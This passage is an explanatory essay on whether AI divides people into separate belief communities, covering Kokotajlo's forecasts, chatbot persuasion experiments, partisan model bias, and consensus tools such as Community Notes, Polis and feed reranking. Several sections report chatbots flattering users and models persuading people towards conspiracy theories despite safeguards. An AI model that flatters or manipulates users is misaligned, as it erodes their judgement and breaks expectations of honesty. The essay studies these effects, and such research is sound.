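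The weak point of arms treaties is enforcement. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does have inspectors, but North Korea expelled them in 2002, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors were able to dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme after 1991 because an American-led coalition had just defeated Iraq in a war. No coalition could have done the same to the United States or the Soviet Union.

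A body strong enough to force the most powerful state to obey would be close to a singleton. A weaker body could enforce the rules only against small countries. Governments could divide control of the enforcer, much as Forethought proposes for command of military robots, so that nobody could use it alone. But the more governments that have to agree, the easier it is to block action. On the United Nations Security Council, each of the five permanent members can veto the use of force against itself.

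## Whether AI splits people into groups with separate beliefs

A treaty banning a weapon works only if the parties can agree on whether someone has broken it, and an election settles who governs only if both sides believe the count. Some researchers fear that AI will destroy this agreement on basic facts by dividing people into separate epistemic communities, groups whose members trust the same sources and accept the same facts. Experiments support parts of their argument, but a detailed forecast that such a split would happen by 2026 was wrong.

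### From cheap persuasion to failed cooperation

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* report on the near future of AI, made an early version of the argument in 2020. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone made a similar case in a 2022 survey of AI's possible long-term effects. Their combined argument has four steps.

The split would begin with persuasion becoming easier. Political campaigns already test their messages on small audiences before sending them to large ones. AI can write a different message for each person, estimate that person's views from what they type, and learn from millions of conversations which approach works. Kokotajlo pointed out that even small improvements could matter. If a change to a slogan led each person who saw it to pass it on to 10 per cent more people, the audience at the twentieth round of sharing would be 6.7 times as large as without the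 change. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a slogan runs out of new people to reach.

Groups choose assistants that confirm their views. Kokotajlo expected ideological movements to use the new tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. Few people would try to brainwash themselves, but many would happily use a tutor or news service that strengthened their existing beliefs.

Clarke and Whittlestone argued that groups with separate beliefs would have little contact with each other, and that people who knew how much convincing material was fake would find it harder to trust any source. As a result, trusted common sources would disappear.

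In the last step, cooperation fails. Clarke and Whittlestone's example was a pandemic worse than Covid in which large parts of the public reject official advice. Under Fearon's theory of war, cooperation could also fail because two sides disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose they dispute something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If A's sources put A's chance of winning at 70 per cent and B's sources put B's at 60 per cent, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B no less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both, even though at least one side's estimate must be too high.

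People can live together with very different values and religions as long as they agree on a fairly short list of facts, such as who won the vote and who broke the truce. Catholics and Protestants in Germany never agreed on doctrine, yet the Peace of Westphalia held because both could tell who had owned a church in 1624. The danger is therefore greatest if AI divides people over basic facts like these.

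Kokotajlo expected slow progress in persuasion, some improvement in defences and a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem would prove more important than getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Fewer ideologies or stickier ones

Kokotajlo originally thought AI would leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies. Large movements have more money and data, so they can build better tools, and central control over those tools would help them prevent breakaway sects. An early reader objected that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became harder to leave. Kokotajlo accepted the point and said he might have been wrong to emphasise the number.

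If ten equal movements merged into two equal ones, the effective number of factions would fall from ten to two. That would look like progress towards unity, though the two could be far more hostile and better organised than the ten. If movements instead became harder to leave, the effective number might not change at all, and the only sign would be that fewer people changed sides.

Stickiness, where people rarely change sides, is probably the more serious problem, and in the extreme case it could make a separation permanent. It also gives leaders less reason to moderate. A party that can win over a tenth of its rival's voters has to say things those voters can accept. If none of them will switch, the party does better by making its own supporters angry enough to vote.

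### The forecast for 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how he expected AI to develop. In the story, AI propaganda grows enormously from 2024 onwards, and highly partisan AI systems sort people into online bubbles. By 2026, liberals and conservatives in the West have moved to completely separate "tech stacks", meaning their own versions of everything from web services to AI models.

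Collier (2026) went through Kokotajlo's story with him for the magazine Asterisk, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo conceded that he had "basically missed this" on propaganda and separate systems. AI propaganda exists, but on a far smaller scale than he had feared.

His failed prediction of a split is informative because he got so much of the technology right. He foresaw models that write notes to themselves before answering, AI agents that browse the web, and assistants that become widely useful in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by then, and he now puts the number in the billions. So neither late technology nor low use explains why the split did not appear.

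Kokotajlo gave Collier several explanations. He usually says that governments, companies and parties have been slower than he feared to use AI for manipulation, though he is no longer sure this is true. He also thinks he misread the politics. In 2021 many technology companies leaned left and moderated their platforms accordingly. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to leave and build their own systems in response. Instead, heavy moderation became less popular, some companies moved towards Donald Trump and others became more openly neutral. Elon Musk bought Twitter, so many conservatives no longer needed to leave, and many left-wing users stayed.

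Some sorting did take place, with Truth Social and Gab attracting the right and Bluesky the left. But as Kokotajlo acknowledged, people built these platforms and moved to them without any push from AI. The platforms are therefore evidence of polarisation, but only weak evidence for his theory of what would cause it.

He remains very uncertain about how much AI has influenced people's opinions. The people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, so the effect could be close to nothing, or as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. He also thinks a competent manipulator would avoid obvious bias. When xAI's Grok model began bringing up "white genocide" in 2025, the incident mostly embarrassed the company. A slight bias across millions of conversations would be much harder to detect.

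These doubts are reasonable, but they concern influence. A split into two separate internets would be obvious, so the forecast was clearly wrong, at least about the date. When readers told Kokotajlo in 2021 that such a split would take longer than five years, he replied that it was a continuation of existing trends, but admitted that predicting a complete right-wing system by 2024 was probably too bold. The failed forecast is therefore evidence against a fast split driven by AI, but much weaker evidence against a slow one.

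### What conversations with AI do to beliefs

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds, and the best-known result is encouraging. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and their evidence for it. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. Among those the model tried to persuade, belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of these believers ended up doubting the theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one true.

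Follow-up work by the same group suggests that the model persuades people mainly through facts, since the effect largely disappeared when the researchers told it not to use evidence. Many psychologists had assumed instead that people hold such beliefs for emotional reasons and that facts would not change their minds. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment but told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and this made little difference.

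However, a January 2026 study by Costello and a larger team found that the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. They recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. A version without safety restrictions was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. The standard version had similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Participants also liked the model better when it argued for the conspiracy.

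Two other results from the January 2026 study are more encouraging. A second conversation that corrected the false claims undid the damage, and telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Some people have long hoped that if every side has powerful tools for making arguments, the side that is right will win. Kokotajlo doubted this in 2020 because two decades of the internet had not had that effect. The experiments suggest that truth has an advantage, but only when whoever runs the model requires it to be accurate.

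The largest study on ordinary political questions, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), tested 19 models on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded mainly by filling their messages with factual claims. Tailoring messages to the individual added little, so there is less reason to fear that personal data will let AI find each person's psychological weak spot. But the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

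In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Critics of persuasion research often suspect that people change their survey answers just to please the researchers. The donation result is harder to explain that way, though donating is still far easier than leaving a party or a church.

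Chatbots change political loyalties less. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters less than two points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was around ten points, perhaps because voters there knew less about the candidates or had heard fewer arguments.

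These results strongly support the claim that persuasion is getting cheaper, but they do not show that it divides people. In most of the experiments, the model argued against what participants believed, and participants moved towards its position. If everybody talked regularly to an assistant that challenged them with accurate evidence, beliefs would probably move closer together. But in ordinary life people choose their own assistant, rather than having researchers choose it for them.

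### Flattering and partisan assistants

In three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering four political topics and four language models, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people enjoyed talking to a flattering chatbot more than to one that disagreed with them, and chose it more often. A short conversation with the flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while the chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants also considered the flattering chatbot unbiased and the one that disagreed heavily biased, so they would be unlikely to correct the problem themselves.

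Flattery is common in models that people already use. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than humans did. Users who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up. Developers have a commercial reason to keep some flattery. Someone at OpenAI told Kokotajlo that product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions, but this account is second-hand.

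A faction needs members who believe roughly the same things, so flattery alone does not create one. A million people whose assistants agree with them may end up with a million slightly different sets of opinions, and each person may become harder to organise. The argument that AI splits people into factions therefore depends more on assistants that give a whole group the same slant.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political decisions with a model that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral, without telling them which. People tended to move towards the model's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. A partisan assistant would therefore influence users from either party, and its effect on society would depend on who used it.

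A simple calculation shows why the share of people using each assistant matters. Suppose two camps stand at 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale. A common assistant takes a position of 50, the first camp also has a partisan assistant at 10, and the second has one at 90. Over a year, each person moves a fifth of the way towards the position of the assistant they use.

| Share of each camp that uses its partisan assistant | Average position of the camps after a year | Gap |
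|---|---|---|
| None | 42 and 58 | 16 |
| 25% | 40 and 60 | 20 |
| 50% | 38 and 62 | 24 |
| All | 34 and 66 | 32 |

The gap starts at 20, so it shrinks if less than a quarter of each camp uses partisan assistants and grows if more than a quarter does. If the partisan assistants were milder, at 30 and 70, the threshold would be half. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured an assistant's effect over a whole year, but the calculation shows that a few partisan assistants need not widen a country's divisions as long as most people use the same assistants as their opponents.

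The average gap can also narrow while a small group in each camp becomes more extreme. If a tenth of each camp used the partisan assistants at 10 and 90, for example, the gap would narrow to 17.6. That tenth would probably be the people who were already the most extreme, and a faction can be dangerous even if it includes less than half the country.

### Do rival models give the same answers?

Separate AI assistants can divide people only if the assistants give different answers. Collier's impression is that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, mostly agree on political controversies and general values. A Chinese developer told her that the Communist Party's influence is a crude outer layer, and that the underlying models reflect the same training text as other companies' models. She suspects that building a model without a mainstream liberal outlook is harder than people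 expected.

Studies of American politics partly support this. David Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models, and most results were left of centre, whoever had made the model. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. On most questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in nearly every model.

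But questionnaires are a poor guide to what users see. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that models often gave different answers when they could write freely than when they had to choose between "agree" and "disagree". Rozado also showed that a modest amount of extra training could turn a model firmly left or right. So the agreement between models reflects what companies have chosen to do, or have left unchanged, more than any technical limit.

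xAI has tried to change it. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok in 2025. After changes made that summer, the answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. The company could clearly push its model, but not with much precision.

Truth Social, which Trump's media company owns, had an obvious motive to build a partisan assistant, but it used a fairly ordinary one from another company. The AI search tool it added in August 2025 ran on technology from Perplexity, a mainstream company. Reporters soon found that the tool relied heavily on conservative news sites but still contradicted Trump on tariffs and the 2020 election.

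Differences are larger between models from different countries. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3 per cent. Maarten Buyl and colleagues examined how models from several regions described about 4,000 political and historical figures. Western and non-Western models differed in whom they praised, particularly when the figures had taken sides in international conflicts. The same model also gave different judgements in English and in Chinese.

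The evidence therefore points more to a split between countries, whose governments can force companies to comply, than to one between parties in the same country. China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009, and its citizens already had a separate internet when the first language models appeared. AI could deepen this existing division.

### How AI could bring beliefs together

The journalist Eric Levitz argued in Vox in March 2026 that AI might make people's beliefs more alike.

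Leading models learn from much the same text, and their makers give extra weight to sources they consider reliable, such as reference works, scientific papers and established newspapers. Training a leading model also costs so much that only a few companies can do it. A television channel can make money from a few million loyal viewers, whereas an AI company wants customers in both parties and in many countries. Kokotajlo made a similar point to Collier, saying that the companies probably prefer to avoid committing to one political faction.

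Customers also pay for assistants that get things right. A business that uses a model to write code or calculate taxes will soon notice if the model makes things up, and companies cannot easily train a model to be careful about tax law but not about vaccines. Social media companies did not face this pressure, because a false post that keeps people scrolling earns as much as a true one.

Evidence from the platform X is mixed. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied about 1.7 million requests from 2025 in which users asked Grok or Perplexity's bot to check a claim. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed a little over half the time and strongly disagreed in about one case in seven. In an accompanying experiment, the bots' verdicts made people's beliefs more accurate. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reaction depended on their political party,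 which did not happen with Perplexity.

This reaction to Grok is a reason to doubt the optimistic view. People can reject a source because of who owns it, even when its answers are nearly the same as those of other sources. If Republicans see a left-wing slant in almost every model, some will want an alternative, and agreement among the big companies may then increase demand for partisan products. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, a backlash against moderation on mainstream platforms had this effect. Whether the same happens with AI assistants probably depends on how often people catch them being unfair about things people can check.

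Even if everyone accepted the answers of a single AI assistant, they could all share its mistakes, and one owner or government could control it. It is therefore useful that Grok and its competitors sometimes disagree. Several independent assistants that differ in their judgements but agree on facts, such as who won an election, would guard against both dangers better than one assistant or two hostile ones.

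### How experts rate the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

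One of the 24 risks was "loss of consensus reality", which the survey described as highly personalised AI misinformation that creates filter bubbles and undermines shared reality. That is very close to the split Kokotajlo had predicted. When the specialists named the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, their answers included:

| Risk | Share who put it in their top three |
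|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence campaigns | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

If the specialists had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5 per cent of them would have chosen each risk. They were therefore clearly more worried about losing a common reality than about most of the other risks, but nearly four in five left it out of their top three. They were slightly more worried about too few people holding power.

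Those with relevant expertise also rated how severe each risk would be. False information that AI spreads by accident scored 3.44 out of 5, the fifth-highest rating. On average, they gave it a 12.8 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. With "pragmatic" measures, the estimate fell below 10 per cent.

The 12.8 per cent figure covers more than the chance that society breaks into factions. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or some comparable harm to rights or democracy. Fraud alone could cause losses that large, and one participant justified a high rating by pointing to the cost of scams. Another counted deaths from Covid and the cost of the war in Ukraine as consequences of people disagreeing. By that reasoning, almost any human conflict would count.

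The estimates are probably too high, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. Saeri and colleagues note that experts on a danger tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Even with new measures, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years, including toxic content and the carbon emissions of data centres.

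One participant dissented, arguing that the extra harm from AI misinformation is limited because people already know little about politics and believe false things they see on television. This argument deserves more attention than an average of participants' views would give it, because it fits what happened after 2021, when AI improved enormously but the information people received changed much less than forecasters had expected.

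### Signs that a split is under way

The earliest sign would be rival groups using different assistants. Pollsters can ask people which assistant they rely on most and which party they support, then track how closely the two are linked. The link would be alarming if most of each party relied on an assistant that hardly anyone in the other party used, but not if Republicans just used Grok somewhat more than Democrats did.

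AI assistants would split people this way only if their answers also diverged. Researchers could test this by putting the same few hundred questions to the main assistants every few months. They should separate questions of value from questions with a checkable answer, because assistants that differ on abortion reflect an existing disagreement, while assistants that start to differ on last year's murder rate or the result of a recount add a new one.

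To find out whether the assistants change beliefs or just attract people who already hold them, researchers would need to assign people to assistants at random. They could pay several thousand volunteers to use their assigned assistant for a year, and measure how far supporters of different parties disagree on factual questions before and after. Most experiments so far have lasted minutes, with follow-ups of weeks or months at most, so they cannot show what years of daily use would do.

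If AI made ideologies stickier, people would change their minds less often. Annual surveys of the same people can track how many switch party, leave a religion or drop a conspiracy theory. If those numbers fell faster among heavy users of partisan assistants than among similar people who used common ones, that would be good evidence for the revised version of Kokotajlo's argument, even if the number of ideologies never changed.

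The most serious signs of a split involve the few facts that people need to settle disputes. Both sides in a country normally accept the same unemployment figures, weather warnings and certified vote counts, even if they complain about them. If a faction sets up its own statistical office or election count, and its judges, police officers and soldiers act on those figures, it has stopped relying on the common ones, and by then it would matter little whether AI had caused the split.

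## Tools that help divided groups agree on facts and decisions

Groups that distrust each other can still agree on particular facts and decisions, but someone has to find the agreement, and each side tends to suspect whoever looks for it. To help, engineers have built tools that pick out corrections both sides find helpful, draft statements for a divided group, or move hostile posts down a social media feed. These tools all need the rival groups to use the same platform or attend the same consultation, so they can do little once people have left for separate systems.

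### How Community Notes selects a correction

Community Notes lets users of X, formerly Twitter, attach short corrections to misleading posts. It began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An open-source algorithm selects the notes shown to everyone based on these ratings.

At first, Birdwatch selected any note that at least 84 per cent of raters found helpful, which a large enough camp could achieve alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, which uses bridging: it selects notes that people who usually disagree both approve of. It predicts each rating with this formula:

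predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The baseline μ is the same for every rating, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The values f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

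The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without labels for left or right. It searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, which places raters who have often disagreed far apart on the scale. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for general helpfulness as for viewpoint, so support from one camp mostly affects a note's slant, f_n, and raises its general helpfulness, i_n, much less. X shows a note publicly only if i_n reaches 0.40.

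Suppose 70 raters belong to a camp at +1 on the scale and 30 to a camp at −1. All have a leniency of zero, and the baseline is 0.12.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger camp | 42 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total approval | 60% | 70% |
| Slant (f_n) | 0 | 0.5 |
| General helpfulness (i_n) | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Shown to everyone | Yes | No |

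For note B, the prediction must be 1 for the larger camp (0.12 + 0.38 + 0.5) and 0 for the smaller one (0.12 + 0.38 − 0.5). Note A needs no slant, because both camps like it equally. The table leaves out the penalties. Including them would lower the two scores to about 0.42 and 0.33 but would not change the outcome.

In this example, a note's score is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the baseline, so a camp gains no advantage from having more raters. But a note doesn't need a majority in each camp. If everyone in one camp and a fifth of the other approved of it, it would score 0.48, the same as note A.

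X's model still uses a single scale with two sides, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). That suits American party politics fairly well. In a country divided by religion, region and language, a note could win approval at both ends of the scale while a third group rejected it.

### Whether the notes work

The notes change what people believe and share. In a survey experiment in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a selected note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a live test, users who saw notes liked or retweeted the posts 25 to 34 per cent less. Wojcik and colleagues worked for Twitter, but outside researchers have also found large effects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites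 one outside team that measured a 46 per cent drop in reposts after a note appeared.

A late note reduces reposts much less. If 70 per cent of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46 per cent lowers the total by only 14 per cent. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites an average delay of more than 24 hours for notes.

Most notes never appear. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, of which 7.9 per cent had "helpful" status and 88 per cent had no verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that about 30 per cent of published notes later disappeared. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that posts that are harder to check are also less likely to get a note. A reader who sees no note therefore can't tell whether the post is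 true, the camps disagree about it or nobody has checked it.

X has tried to fix the shortage with AI. Since September 2025 outside developers have been able to run programs that propose notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 per cent a year later. X's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026. When it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, it did so first 60 per cent of the time.

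The supply of raters has not kept up with the number of proposed notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that proposed notes grew by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. Together, these figures imply that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3 per cent. A note's credibility comes from agreement between people, which AI can't supply however many notes it writes.

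X's way of choosing reliable raters may weaken that agreement. Since September 2022, volunteers have earned the right to write notes by rating in line with the final verdicts. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the smaller camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and that controversial subjects received fewer notes than other subjects. They argue that raters in the minority began to vote with the majority to protect their standing. But Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 may have caused some of the change.

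Organised groups are another threat. Selvam and colleagues calculated that coordinated raters could push up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They say X has since deployed countermeasures.

Bridging is a good defence against both dangers. It gives rival camps some shared corrections, and because X publishes the code and the ratings, outsiders can check whether the owner has tampered with a result, though the owner can still change the rules or close the system. Meta's 2025 decision to replace its American fact-checkers with a similar system also looks risky, since note writers often rely on fact-checkers' work.

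### An AI mediator

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements for a group that disagrees, whereas Community Notes can only choose between notes that somebody has already proposed. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the machine in the journal *Science* in 2024.

A handful of people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants write criticisms of the winning statement. The first model then drafts revisions, the second ranks those in the same way, and the participants themselves judge the result.

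The voting rule does not protect minorities. It compares the drafts in pairs, so a draft that three of five people rank first wins every comparison, even if the other two hate it. Minorities depend on the first model to write drafts that take account of their views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly by how many people held them, but the revised ones gave minority views too much weight.

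The experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The margin was modest, and the human mediators were other participants doing the job for the first time rather than professionals. In practice, though, a machine can serve thousands of groups at once.

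The machine does not check facts, so a group can unite around a statement that is false, or one that is too vague to help with a decision. Nearly everyone will approve of "housing should be affordable and new buildings should respect the neighbourhood", but that doesn't help a council decide whether to accept or reject a particular tower. To test whether a statement is specific enough, a group can check whether it rules out any of the options being considered.

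Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never thought discussion should aim at consensus. Others worry that such tools turn political conflicts into technical problems. These criticisms are strongest when one side has a real grievance and the other benefits from delay, because a soothing joint statement then helps the side that already has the advantage.

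People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Their suspicion is reasonable. Experiments show that language models can change people's minds, and whoever runs the mediator controls its instructions. If the sceptics mostly belong to one camp, that camp will be underrepresented in the discussion. Participants also have to read and write a lot, which is one reason *Habermolt* (2026) uses AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf.

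### Taiwan's online consultations

The best-known use of these ideas in government began in Taiwan, where volunteer programmers and officials set up a consultation process called vTaiwan after large student protests in 2014. It used Polis, an online tool in which people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. Participants cannot reply to each other, which removes much of the reward for insults. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote and highlights statements that all the groups support.

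Polis scores agreement by multiplying the groups' approval rates. A statement with 60 per cent support in each of two groups scores 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. One with 100 per cent support in the first group and 20 per cent in the second scores 0.2, although the two statements would tie in the Community Notes example. Multiplication is therefore the safer rule when a decision needs real support from every group.

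In 2015 vTaiwan took up the dispute over Uber, the ride-hailing company. Supporters and opponents formed separate groups, but both backed requirements such as passenger insurance and proper licences. The government wrote much of this into new rules the following year. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after the government sharply raised fines, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-hire firms.

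Polis helped the public agree on what the rules should say, but Uber still had a financial interest in ignoring them, which changed only because the state could collect fines. Armed factions have no authority above them that can enforce an agreement, so neither a mediator nor bargaining through AI agents would solve their commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a deal.

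Taiwan's government did not have to follow vTaiwan's results, and officials used it less after about 2018. vTaiwan was mostly used for questions about regulating digital business and was never a way to settle the island's deepest division, over relations with China.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry tried something closer to AI mediation. It texted invitations to randomly chosen people, and about 450 of them discussed online fraud and manipulated content in small groups on video calls with an automated moderator. That July, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to check who pays for advertisements. The law passed quickly, but the issue was an easy one because hardly anyone defends fraudulent advertisements.

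### Changing what feeds show

Social media feeds can reach people who don't attend consultations. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether moving hostile political posts down the feed would reduce hostility between parties. The study appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

Researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election, and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, the extension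 moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree feeling thermometer, while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, and seeing more increased them, but these effects did not appear in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

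The effect was real but small, and its true size in the group with fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

A larger and longer test points in the same direction. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election, comparing five algorithms with a control group. On average across the five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. A broader index of hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a typical person about one place in a line of 100 people ordered by hostility.

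| Outcome, averaged over the five algorithms | Result |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties | Slightly lower |
| Trust in people generally | Up 1.7 points out of 100 |
| Support for partisan violence | No clear effect |
| Empathy with the other side | No clear effect |
| News knowledge | No clear effect |
| Users' reported experience | Slightly worse |
| Active time per day | Facebook −0.37 minutes, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 |

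Only two of the algorithms had clear effects individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news from a politically varied list of sources. Promoting constructive posts alone had no clear effect.

Stray and colleagues argue that the effect would be larger if a platform changed its feed for everyone. Their extension didn't work on phones, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to post differently if outrage no longer brought them an audience. This is plausible but untested. For preventing fragmentation, the lack of any clear effect on support for violence matters more than the 1.5-degree increase in warmth.

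Reranking also gives platform owners a great deal of power. Piccardi and colleagues showed that the same method can increase hostility as easily as reduce it. One of their eight features was biased judgement of politicised facts, and whoever defines that bias decides which political arguments people see less often. A government could have its critics demoted as hostile when the public most needed their warnings about it.

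Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence that feeds already influence politics. In their seven-week experiment, users who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm moved towards more conservative opinions on some current issues, although their party loyalties did not detectably change. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect, partly because people kept following the activist accounts it had led them to. A regulator who waits for clear evidence of manipulation may therefore be too late to undo its effects.

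The safest version would let users choose among several published ranking methods and let outside researchers test them. This would limit the owner's power, though the most hostile users would probably choose the feed with the most hostile posts.

### Proposals for tracking who is reliable

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes several more ambitious tools. These are ideas and early prototypes, and no field experiment has tested whether they bring rival groups closer together.

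One such tool would track the reliability of politicians, commentators and companies. It would collect a person's public statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the claims against primary sources, the predictions against events and the promises against what the person did. Readers would see a separate score for each kind of statement and how it was calculated. Forethought estimates the cost at a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person.

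The tracker would have trouble with the subjects that divide people. Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust in controversial areas. But if each camp checks statements against its own sources, its tracker will rate its own leaders as honest. A common list of sources would avoid this, but people would fight over who writes it. People could also game the scores by making only dull, safe statements or by deleting old ones, so Forethought would reward interesting claims and track deletions. It expects unreliable people to attack the tool, and perhaps to build rival ones.

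Forethought also wants public tests of AI systems for bias and manipulation. In a "flip test", testers would describe the same scandal to a model twice, once at its own developer and once at a competitor, and compare its verdicts. They could also swap two political parties, or reverse the opinion a user appears to hold to see whether the model flatters people. Another test would check whether a model's confidence is accurate. For example, about 80 per cent of the claims it calls 80 per cent likely should turn out to be true. Developers could train their models to pass a fixed set of tests, so testers would have to keep changing the questions.

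This is probably the most useful of the proposals. It doesn't need mass adoption, because a few journalists and large customers could put pressure on developers. It would also help detect the slight, widespread bias that Kokotajlo considers hardest to notice. A flip test can show that a model applies different standards to different parties, though not which answer is right.

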